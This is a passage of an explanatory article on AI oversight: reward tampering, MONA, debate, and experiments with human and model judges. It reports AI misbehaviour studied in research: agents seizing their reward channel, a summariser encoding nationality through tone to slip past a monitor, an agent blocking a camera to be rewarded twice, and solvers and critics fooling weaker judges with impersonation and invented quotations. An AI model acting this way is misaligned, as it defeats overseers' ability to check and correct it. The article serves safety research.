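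In these examples, people are better off when the assistant doesn't ask. But an AI with different goals could also skip the question, and someone who doesn't know what the AI knows may be unable to tell it from the assistant. To keep control, people could insist that the assistant always ask, and accept an average of 1 instead of 1.75.

### Taking control of the reward

The off-switch game assumes that the system's goal is already to do what is good for people. Reinforcement learning usually starts with a reward, and the system's aims depend on what it learns from that reward. In an example from Arbital's *Environmental goals*, people want an AI to put an apricot on a plate, and they press a button to reward it when it succeeds. A sufficiently capable AI might find other ways to receive the same signal, such as taking control of the button or the channel that carries it.

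Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent can't determine from observation what its reward is meant to indicate. People send a reward when something in the world satisfies them, and the agent has to work out what that was. It may conclude that the reward itself satisfied them. No observation can refute this, because people also sent the reward every time something else satisfied them. An agent that reaches this conclusion has an incentive to control the reward directly.

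An agent that controls the button could be dangerous even if its only goal is to keep pressing it. People might try to take the button back, and the agent could always use more resources to prevent that. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food. In an article for The Decoder, they wrote that deploying one would "likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

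The conclusion depends on several assumptions, and there are circumstances in which each could fail.

| What the agent must be like | In the apricot example | When the assumption could fail |
|---|---|---|
| It forms good hypotheses about its goal | It considers both the apricot and the signal | Training gives it habits and no goal based on reward |
| It plans rationally and values learning | It wants to test which one matters | It does what worked before without running tests |
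| It has no strong bias towards the intended goal | It takes the signal seriously as a possible goal | The apricot is a much more natural thing for it to learn |
| It can test the difference cheaply | It presses the button once with no apricot | Tampering brings an immediate, heavy penalty |
| Some available action would control the reward | It can reach the button | It has very few possible actions |
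| It can defeat people who resist | It keeps hold of the button | People keep control of its power supply |

The most common objection is that a trained agent may not pursue reward at all. Reward changes an agent during training, and an agent rewarded for getting apricots may end up caring about apricots, or about something else that happened to go with them. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) accepts that an agent may not learn to optimise its training reward, but argues that trained agents can still have incentives to seek power. The objection is often supported by a comparison with people, because evolution shaped them with pleasure and pain, but most want more from life than pleasure. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses this objection and whether the comparison with evolution is strong enough to dismiss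 the worry that agents will pursue reward.

One answer is that an agent can have an incentive to tamper with its reward without wanting reward for its own sake. It only has to use reward to learn what counts as success, and then pursue success for some other reason. This answer is strongest for agents that keep learning from rewards while they work, as Silver and Sutton recommend. The health assistant they describe might discover that it could raise its reward by changing the heart-rate readings. The argument applies less well to a language model that receives no rewards after its release.

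How well penalties stop an agent from learning to work its own reward buttons may depend on how the agent learns. In an online discussion of a similar case, one participant expected that an agent learning by trial and error would never discover how to work the buttons if random presses were usually punished, but that many agents that plan with a model of the world would, because they can work out what the buttons do before pressing them. These predictions, which are not experimental results, suggest that penalties would work best on less capable agents.

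Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out that an AI with only a few possible actions may have no way to control its reward, while internet access could give it many ways. Limiting access is therefore a sensible precaution. The last assumption is easier to accept for a superintelligence than for current systems, although people would start the contest in control of the machines.

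So Cohen and colleagues have not shown that every advanced AI would seize control of its reward. But if an agent met these conditions, its dependence on human approval would make it dangerous, because the people who give approval could also withhold it.

### Rewarding only what people can foresee

Cohen and colleagues discuss, with reservations, a remedy called myopia, which means training an agent to care only about immediate reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this in *MONA*. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, also rewards the agent for steps that an overseer expects to be useful later.

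Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a step for everything that follows from it. If an early step makes it easier to fool a later test, training reinforces that step, even if nobody understands why it helped. MONA rewards each step with

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help in future. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing how things turn out. A cautious company might similarly pay an employee for each plan that the board finds sensible, and pay no bonus for profits that the board can't explain.

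Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods in three experiments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It got one reward if the tests were correct and another if the program passed them. Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both earn 1 point for being correct, but the program earns 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1 on the trivial ones. Ordinary training uses the total reward, which is 1.6 for thorough tests and 2 for trivial ones, so it reinforces writing trivial tests. Under MONA, the test-writing step earns 1 point for either kind, so the model has no incentive to write trivial tests.

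With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, and its reward rose while its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the reward was lower but the programs were better. Both methods used the same rewards, so the improvement didn't come from better supervision.

In the second experiment, a model summarised loan applications, then used only its summary to decide whether to accept each one. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described the finances of a Welsh teacher with almost no money left after expenses favourably, but for an English teacher with the same finances, it wrote that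 the low margin needed careful consideration, which signalled that it should reject her. The monitor penalised neither summary. The model trained with MONA didn't learn to do this, and performed about as well as possible without using nationality.

The third experiment tested a simple case of an agent taking control of its reward. A simulated agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera would end the task once it had. An agent trained to plan far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then collected the reward twice. The agent trained with MONA pushed in a single box, as intended.

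The method stops working if the overseer's approval depends on results. In a variation of the loan experiment, the researchers replaced the overseer's estimate with the score that a fixed copy of the decision-making model later achieved. The summaries began to carry hidden information about nationality again, because it improved the score. Approval has to depend on whether a step looks sensible in advance, which is the prejudgement that Silver and Sutton want to eliminate.

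MONA therefore produces the kind of system that the argument from training requires, one that doesn't learn long-term strategies beyond what its overseers can recognise as promising. Human foresight limits this system because developers chose to train it that way. The system could still surpass people, since an overseer can recognise a good step without being able to think of it. But Farquhar and colleagues say that a move like AlphaGo's 37th would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn this way, because its value surprised the experts. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think better monitoring is enough. They developed it for systems whose strategies people can't evaluate, which are also the systems that could lose the most by giving up surprising strategies.

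MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. The programming model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, and a chatbot could still flatter its user in one reply. MONA doesn't remove goals that a model acquired elsewhere in training, either. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step, so Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step no larger than people can evaluate accurately.

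## How could AI help people judge work beyond their own ability?

Developers could have AI help evaluators judge more, rather than keep each step small enough for people to evaluate, as MONA does. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, attribute several proposals to the hope that as AI improves, people can use it to strengthen their own judgement. The proposals differ in what a person still has to judge.

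### Critics, helpers and copies

The simplest proposal is to have one AI model critique another's work, as in Leike's example of a second model that points to a bug. A person then decides which of the listed faults are real and how much they matter, and both models are trained on those judgments. But a critic rewarded for convincing criticism may learn to raise faults that only sound serious.

Recursive reward modelling trains AI helpers in stages. Suppose people want an AI to design hospitals but can't tell a good design from a bad one. They first train helpers on narrower tasks that they can judge, such as measuring how long it takes to move a patient from a ward to an operating theatre. People then use the helpers' reports to score whole designs, and those scores train the designer. The finished designer could in turn help people judge plans for a regional health system. People judge the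 work at every stage, but after the first stage they rely on helpers trained earlier, so a fault in an early helper can affect all the later stages.

In iterated amplification, people show the AI how to build an answer instead of scoring finished work. A person who can't answer a hard question splits it into easier ones, gives these to copies of the current AI, and combines their replies. The AI then trains to produce the combined answer directly. In the next round, the person works with copies of this improved AI, so the questions can be harder. If each question splits into ten, six rounds of splitting produce a million small questions, far more than one person could handle. People use their judgement to split questions and combine replies, but no one has the job of looking for mistakes, so a wrong reply to a small question may end up in the final answer.

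### How a debate finds one wrong number

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposing sides before a weaker judge. Training rewards the side that the judge picks.

Suppose one debater, Alice, states the total of a list of about a million numbers, and the other, Bob, says it is wrong. Alice must then give a total for each half of the list, and the two must add up to her original total. If her original total was wrong, at least one of the new totals must be wrong too, so Bob picks that half and Alice splits it again. After 20 halvings, only one number is left, and the judge checks Alice's figure for it against the list.

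With eight numbers, the same process takes three rounds. Here the list is 4, 9, 2, 5, 3, 6, 7, 1, which adds up to 37, but Alice claims 31.

| Numbers in dispute | Alice's total | True total | How Alice splits her total | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 9, 2, 5, 3, 6, 7, 1 | 31 | 37 | 20 + 11 | The second half |
| 3, 6, 7, 1 | 11 | 17 | 9 + 2 | The second half |
| 7, 1 | 2 | 8 | 1 + 1 | The first number |
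| 7 | 1 | 7 | – | The judge looks, and Alice loses |

If Alice had been honest, all her totals would have been right, and Bob would have ended up disputing a number plainly in the list. Catching Alice doesn't prove Bob's own total is right, so he would have to defend it the same way.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which one debater writes a large change to a program and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The programmer traces the function step by step, the reviewer disputes a step that relies on a software library, and the programmer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the company runs a different version. The judge can settle the dispute by checking the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

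A dishonest debater can evade challenges more easily in ordinary language than with numbers, by making a vague claim and later saying it meant something else. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes research at OpenAI that led to a remedy called cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of its opponent saved from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know how the argument continued, so it can't adjust its meaning to fit. This is easier with AI than with people, because nobody can save a person's earlier state of mind.

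*FindTheFlaws*, a 2025 dataset of annotated errors for research on oversight, allows for the judge to sometimes be an AI trained to predict human judgements, like the reward model in RLHF.

### What debate can settle in theory

Irving, Christiano and Amodei compared debate with a simpler arrangement in which one system presents an answer and its evidence. They modelled the judge as a computer limited to polynomial time, the same limit used to define NP, which means that its number of steps may grow only as a fixed power of the size of the question. With one system presenting evidence, this judge can settle questions in NP, such as whether some of 50 numbers add up to one million. With two debaters who play optimally, the judge can decide any question in PSPACE, the set of questions that a computer can answer when its memory is limited in the same way, however long it takes. PSPACE contains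 all of NP, and most computer scientists believe that it is larger.

Debate can let a person judge a claim without checking every case a proof would have to cover. Suppose someone claims that the first player in a board game can force a win, and the opponent has two possible replies at each of 20 turns. A written proof would have to cover about a million sequences of replies. In a debate, each debater plays one side and the judge watches a single game. If both play perfectly, the result shows whether the claim is true.

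Memory matters because the debaters can split a long computation as they split the list of numbers. A computer with a modest memory could run for $2^{1000}$ steps before it gave an answer. Alice writes down what the memory would contain at the halfway point, and Bob picks the half that he thinks is wrong. They split that half in the same way, and after 1,000 rounds the judge has one step to check.

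However, a debater might need to run a computation for $2^{1000}$ steps to know what the memory contained at the halfway point, and no real computer could do that. The theorem avoids this problem by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the judge makes no mistake about the last step. Later versions model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any question with yes or no. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses this model, in which a good set of rules solves many kinds of problem with few questions to the person.

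Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of a debate the judge has to read. Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation has $s$ simple logical steps, then

$$\text{bits the judge reads} \leq \log_2 s + 3$$

For a computation of a million steps, the judge reads about 20 bits to find where Bob is pointing, then three more for that step's result and two inputs. A billion steps would take about 33 bits in total. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a question with a million bits of input needs only around 20 queries. That is the minimum when the answer depends on all of the input. Longer computations need more queries, but the number grows very slowly.

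This result weakens the idea that a shortage of human attention must hold AI back, since people could supervise an enormous amount of work with a few well-chosen checks. But reading a bit, a single 0 or 1, takes far less judgement than deciding whether a medical plan is wise. The result also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many queries a debate would need if it had to consult people about their values.

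### When nobody can find the flaw

A debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. A physicist who sees plans for a perpetual-motion machine with a thousand parts knows the machine can't work, but may not find the faulty part. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020, after it came up unplanned in experiments.

The standard example is a dispute about whether a huge number is prime. Suppose it is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and ordinary computers have no known fast way to find them. Alice claims the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says none of them contains a factor. Bob knows this is false, but he can only guess which range to dispute. Alice splits that range into smaller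 ones, and Bob has to guess again. If an argument has a million steps and one flaw, a debater who has to guess will find the flaw in about one debate in a million.

Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so questioning her won't reveal it. The judge also can't side with Bob whenever he insists that there must be a flaw somewhere, because he could say that about any long argument. So the judge learns very little from Bob's failure to find a flaw, even though the method depends on that failure being good evidence that the argument is sound.

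In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed one solution, doubly-efficient debate. Debaters must write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater can then always win with a realistic amount of computing, even against an opponent with far more, and the judge still checks only a small part of the argument. The method assumes a complete argument exists and is short enough to write. Alice could not write out a check of every possible factor of the huge number, so her trick would fail. But an honest programmer would have to explain every part of the program in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance, and this would take up much of the time that debate was supposed to save.

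### Letting the opponent be unsure

The same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025. It doesn't need the complete argument, and Bob can say that something is wrong without saying where. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely they are to be true. Alice then chooses one of the smaller claims and bets on whether Bob's probability is too low or too high. Apart from a factor that makes later rounds count for more, her reward is

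$$\text{reward} = b \times (\text{outcome} - p)$$

where $p$ is Bob's probability, the outcome is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it doesn't, and $b$ is +1 for a bet that $p$ is too low and −1 for a bet that it is too high. Until the last round, the outcome comes from Bob's own estimates for the next set of smaller claims, so Alice gains if she can show that he is inconsistent. A human verdict decides the last bet.

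Suppose Alice splits a false claim into four parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that one of the four is false and gives each a 75% chance of being true. If Alice bets that 75% is too low for one of them, she gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 the other time, so she gains nothing on average. Under the old rules, Bob would have had to guess which part was false and would have been wrong three times in four.

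Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it knows the answer to every smaller claim and its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of those claims only slightly affect the conclusion. They also prove that a dishonest prover, even with an unstable argument, can't gain much on average against an estimator with somewhat more computing power.

Whether an argument is stable depends on how it uses its evidence. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, discrediting a few of them still leaves a majority in its favor. A chain of 1,000 steps that must all be right is much more fragile. If each step is 99.9% certain and errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one step is wrong. Prover-estimator debate rejects fragile arguments even when they are true, because it has no way to distinguish them from false ones.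 Mathematical proofs are often fragile, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking those with a proof checker such as Lean and using debate for other arguments.

The guarantee also has practical limits. It covers the average over many questions, so a verdict on any one of them may be wrong. The computation the estimator needs grows roughly eightfold with each extra claim it has to consider at once, so the prover can make only a few at a time. Nobody had tested the method in experiments when AISI described it in its research agenda. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected an error in the original proof's definition of stability.

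### What else has to be true

Even a perfect set of debating rules would be only part of the case that a particular AI is safe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out the other parts for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The danger they consider is sabotage, for example by reporting false results. Their argument needs these conditions:

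| Condition | Why the argument needs it | Does it concern the human judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Training makes the agent good at debate | An agent that never tries the winning strategies can't learn them | No |
| Obfuscated arguments don't win | Otherwise a dishonest agent could do well | No |
| People give good answers to the questions that reach them | Their answers determine what training rewards | Yes |
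| The agent stays honest in use because its training continues | It could become less honest after release | Partly, since the continued training also needs good verdicts |
| The agent's work can tolerate some errors | Debate is meant to make the agent mostly honest, not perfectly so | No |

The final condition excludes many of the cases people worry about most. A false research result may do little harm if other researchers repeat the experiment. But if a single dishonest action could release a dangerous virus, an agent that is almost always honest would not be safe enough. Buhl and colleagues present the sketch as a guide to unsolved problems, so it doesn't show that any existing system meets the conditions.

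### When the judge makes predictable mistakes

It is hard to guarantee that the human judge will answer well, because the debaters influence which questions the judge gets. Suppose the judge always misreads a 7 as a 1, and Alice's false total of 31 depends on this mistake. Bob traces the error to the 7 as before, but the judge sees a 1 and rules for Alice, even though Bob argued perfectly.

A judge could catch a random mistake by looking again, but a systematic mistake recurs every time, and training rewards any debater that learns to exploit it. Irving (2025) warns in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that the questions at the end of a debate may be very different from those people normally answer. People might be wrong about only 1% of ordinary questions, but skilled debaters could steer most debates into that 1%.

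Irving's partial remedy is to let Bob overrule the judge on a small share of questions. Alice can then win only with an argument that would survive that many mistakes by the judge, wherever they were. Bob could use this power to correct the misread 7, but he could also use it against an honest total, because changing one number changes the sum. A reader objected that Bob might use all his overrulings on the few questions that matter to the dispute, since these would be a tiny share of all possible questions.

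The same reader asked how anyone could measure people's error rate on questions with no answer key. One reply was that larger teams with more time and expertise could sometimes provide better answers for comparison. The other was to raise Bob's allowance until it started to prevent useful work, then lower it a little. The allowance would then depend on how much work people wanted done rather than on their error rate.

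Many of the questions in a real debate would also be harder than reading a number. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that current methods assume one person can judge each small question clearly and correctly. In alignment research, one such question might be how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether the next model is scheming (secretly working against its developers), and experts may disagree about the answer. Splitting up the problem still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true of alignment research.

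People may also share a bias about the safety research that many organisations plan to automate using scalable oversight. Irving notes that "people love to be optimistic" about new safety schemes, and a debater defending a flawed scheme could exploit this optimism.

*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists five weaknesses in human supervision: biased judgement, conflicting values, limited attention, difficulty imagining what would have happened otherwise, and limited expertise. Debate helps most with limited attention and expertise, because it gives the judge a small question instead of a large one. It doesn't make the judge less biased about the small question, or settle whose values should decide it.

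### Juries with different weaknesses

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argued in another 2026 paper that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. They proposed juries whose members make different mistakes, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). If one juror misreads 7s, another misreads 4s and a third misreads 9s, a majority will still read every number correctly, and Alice's trick will fail.

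If three jurors are each wrong about 1% of questions and their mistakes are independent, a majority is wrong about only 0.03%. That is a great improvement when questions are chosen at random, but the jury would still be wrong about roughly 300 of a million possible questions, and a dishonest debater needs to steer the debate to only one of them. Voudouris, Witte and Akata therefore want juries to be reliable on any claim that a debater could steer towards, not just on average. They leave open whether jurors should discuss the case, how much weight to give to confident jurors, and whether to mix people with AI.

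Jurors can also differ in what they know. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider questions that no single expert can answer. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. For each multiple-choice question, their method picks one option at random and asks a specialist in that field whether it is right. When the specialist rules it out, the evaluators record whether the AI avoided that option. If there are $K$ options and the AI avoids the excluded one in a share $q$ of cases, its estimated accuracy is

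$$\text{accuracy} = (K - 1)q - (K - 2)$$

With four options, an AI that avoids the excluded option 90% of the time is right only about 70% of the time, because a wrong answer will often avoid the excluded option by luck. In this example, evaluators would need nearly four times as many of these partial verdicts as known correct answers to measure accuracy with the same precision. The method lets people measure a system that knows more than any of them, provided that the specialists are right about their own fields. It also requires a list of options that includes the correct answer, which a research plan or a company strategy doesn't come with.

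## How well has AI-assisted evaluation worked in experiments?

The theory of debate describes what a judge could achieve by answering small questions reliably, but not how reliable real judges are. Researchers have therefore tested debate and several simpler kinds of help with people and weaker AI models as judges. The help often made judges more accurate, but the gains were usually modest, and some disappeared with a different judge.

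### Testing a judge who doesn't know the answer

These experiments need a question too hard for the judge, a model that knows more than the judge, and a correct answer that only the researchers can see. The judge reads the model's arguments and gives a verdict, which the researchers then grade. Bowman and colleagues' medical example has this structure, with clinicians as the graders.

The researchers also have to put the judge at a disadvantage. They can hide from the judge a document the model has read, use a smaller model as the judge, or recruit people who know little about the subject.

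The result depends a good deal on what the method is compared with. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. In most versions, researchers assign it the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50%. In open consultancy, the AI argues for whichever answer it thinks is right. If it is right 75% of the time, a judge can score 75% by always believing it. A method that raised judges' accuracy from 55% to 70% would then have helped them, but less than always believing the AI would have.

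### Debates about a hidden story

The first strong results came from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), in which judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. Two models that had read the story argued for different answers over three rounds, and a tool marked which of their quotations appeared in the story.

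| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while persuasive consultants made them less accurate. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer faces no opposition, so greater skill only makes that answer more convincing. In a debate, both sides become more skilful, but the side with the right answer has better quotations to use.

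A superintelligence's advantage over people would go beyond having read a document they hadn't. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore also tested debate on tasks with no hidden text. Debate still beat consultancy when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random. It also beat a judge answering alone when the debaters had a text to quote from, but results on the other tasks were mixed. Some of its earlier success probably came from debaters finding the right passage for the judge.

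### People who start with a false belief

Carro and colleagues tested debate in October 2026 on people who had opinions but no text to consult. They analysed 507 human judgements from five experiments on ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Each participant first chose between a true and a false general statement about the topic. In each experiment, roughly half chose the false one.

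The participants then judged a more specific claim, read a debate about it, and judged it again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each of whom had three turns of up to 100 words. One debate was about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or ended research that had failed. One debater pointed to the 1973 ban and to Concorde, which entered service in 1976. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

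In the main debate experiment, 38 of the 92 participants (41.3%) were right before the debate and 53 (57.6%) were right after it. Nineteen people corrected a mistake, and only four gave up a correct answer. Most of the improvement came from people who had started with the false general belief, whose accuracy rose from 20% to 44%.

Reading the debates moved people towards the truth, but more than four in ten were still wrong afterwards. That error rate would make debate a poor basis for deciding whether to trust a system, especially as these debates concerned facts that anyone could look up.

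Consultancy didn't improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8% among 80 other participants, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. Sixteen people corrected a mistake and 18 abandoned a correct answer. The final scores for debate and consultancy are only nine points apart, which could easily be chance with groups this small. The stronger evidence for debate is that it rarely led people to abandon a correct answer.

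Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as those who answered the debated question. This suggests that they learned something about the topic, but their accuracy was not clearly better than guessing.

Human accuracy was highest when verdicts were combined. After the experiments, Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes, giving more weight to confident voters. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. A simple majority vote reached 62.5%.

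Participants' confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right. Of the judgements made with at least 85% confidence after a debate, 75% were correct, although these were little more than a quarter of all judgements. Discussing a debate in small groups hardly changed participants' accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. An organisation that wanted better verdicts might therefore do as well to collect three separate opinions as to hold a group discussion.

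### When the judge is a weaker model

Developers would like AI to do much of the judging because people are slow and expensive. In experiments, however, the same debates helped some AI judges and hindered others.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
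| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The models had probably already learned many of the facts, so debate could add little and a persuasive false argument could mislead them. Carro and colleagues also told models to start with a false belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. These figures are hard to interpret because a model told to believe something may not behave like a person who believes it.

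Panels of identical models did badly. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In panels of three copies that didn't have to agree, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a correct answer (about 26% of the time) than a wrong one (about 18%). Discussion helped mixed panels of seven judges drawn from a pool of five models, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. This fits the proposal for juries with different weaknesses, but the researchers had also given these judges different personalities, so the mixture of models may not have caused the improvement. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three.

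*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a more specific explanation of why debate helps some model judges. In the experiments, a stronger model solved a programming or logic problem. A critic, played by the same model, could agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model decided whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, the solver defended its answer without a critic.

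They scored the judges with a measure called F1, which combines precision $P$ (how often a verdict is right when the judge gives it) and recall $R$ (the share of relevant cases it catches):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The final score averages the F1 for "correct" verdicts and the F1 for "incorrect" ones. If a solver is right 70% of the time, a judge who approves every answer is 70% accurate. The judge's F1 is about 82% for "correct" but zero for "incorrect", so the final score is only 41%.

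| Problems | Stronger model (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain from a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 points |
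| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 points |

Two conditions separated the three successes from the two failures: the critic had to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims. In the failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges also checked the solution much less often once they had seen a criticism, and summarised the criticism instead of checking it.

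Where debate worked, it reduced the false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points without making judges reject many more correct solutions. False positives do the most damage in training because they reward bad work. But Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairings, so they present their explanation as a hypothesis. Two pairings met neither condition and the other three met both, so the experiment can't show whether either condition alone would be enough.

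Further rounds of argument did not measurably improve on the critic's first response. This is convenient, because a single critique takes less work than a debate. But it also makes the experiment stronger evidence for criticism than for debate as theorists conceive it, in which many rounds narrow a large dispute to one small question.

### Training against a critic

Debate may be more useful during training, when a model has thousands of chances to find its judge's weaknesses. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to play both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. The only judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained during the experiment and could solve about two-thirds of the problems. It gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six were favourable, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received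 0.25.

Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The judge's approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy fell.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy held near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model that trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore recovered

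$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%$$

of the gap between training on a weak judge's opinion and training on the truth. The percentage makes a gain of two points sound large. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the fact that accuracy didn't collapse, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The researchers also had to restrain the critic, which in early trials wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every dispute because the judge favoured length. They then penalised criticisms that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. This worked, but a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. The researchers think that without a restriction of this kind, training through debate would normally produce a critic that exploits the judge. They also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and others, in which accuracy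 rose but the critic learned to fool the judge with false objections.

A separate test by Kenton and colleagues shows that this happens so easily because the critic had trouble convincing the judge of the truth, even when it could work out the truth itself. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when trained to do so, but it learned only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

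The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. The critic began to invent quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply restored almost all of the lost accuracy, although both sides resorted to capital letters and accusations. A reply had made no difference with the stronger judge. Extra rounds may matter most when a judge can't check the work unaided, which is the situation people would face with a superintelligence.

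In another experiment, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, but training soon overrode the instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win. The reward also overrode good instructions, as critics told to confirm correct solutions learned to quibble with them instead.

### When two models settle it between themselves

In a debate, each model keeps defending its side even after seeing a better argument. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead let either model adopt the other's answer after each exchange. The two models, which had started with different answers, looked for the specific point that caused their disagreement. A weaker model then read the discussion and gave a verdict.

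Jiang and colleagues used 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of the two models had been right at first. Averaged over two pairs of models and two judges, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate arguments, with no interaction | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% |
| Always taking the answer of the better model in each pair | 64.6% |

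Collaboration beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets. But the table also shows that debate did worse than two arguments written separately, and that nothing beat trusting the better model. (A real judge may not know which one that is.)

GPT-4o-mini, one of the two judges, contributed little. When the two models agreed, as they nearly always did in the end, it accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. The score therefore mostly measures how often the two models persuade each other of the correct answer, and only slightly how well anyone oversees them. If they agree on a false answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap", the judge will probably accept that too. The method assumes that both models follow their instructions and reason reliably. It helped the weakest judge most, and stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

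Agreement is good evidence only if the models tend to make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far mistakes overlap. Their method extends an older formula:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{expected}}}{1 - c_{\text{expected}}}$$

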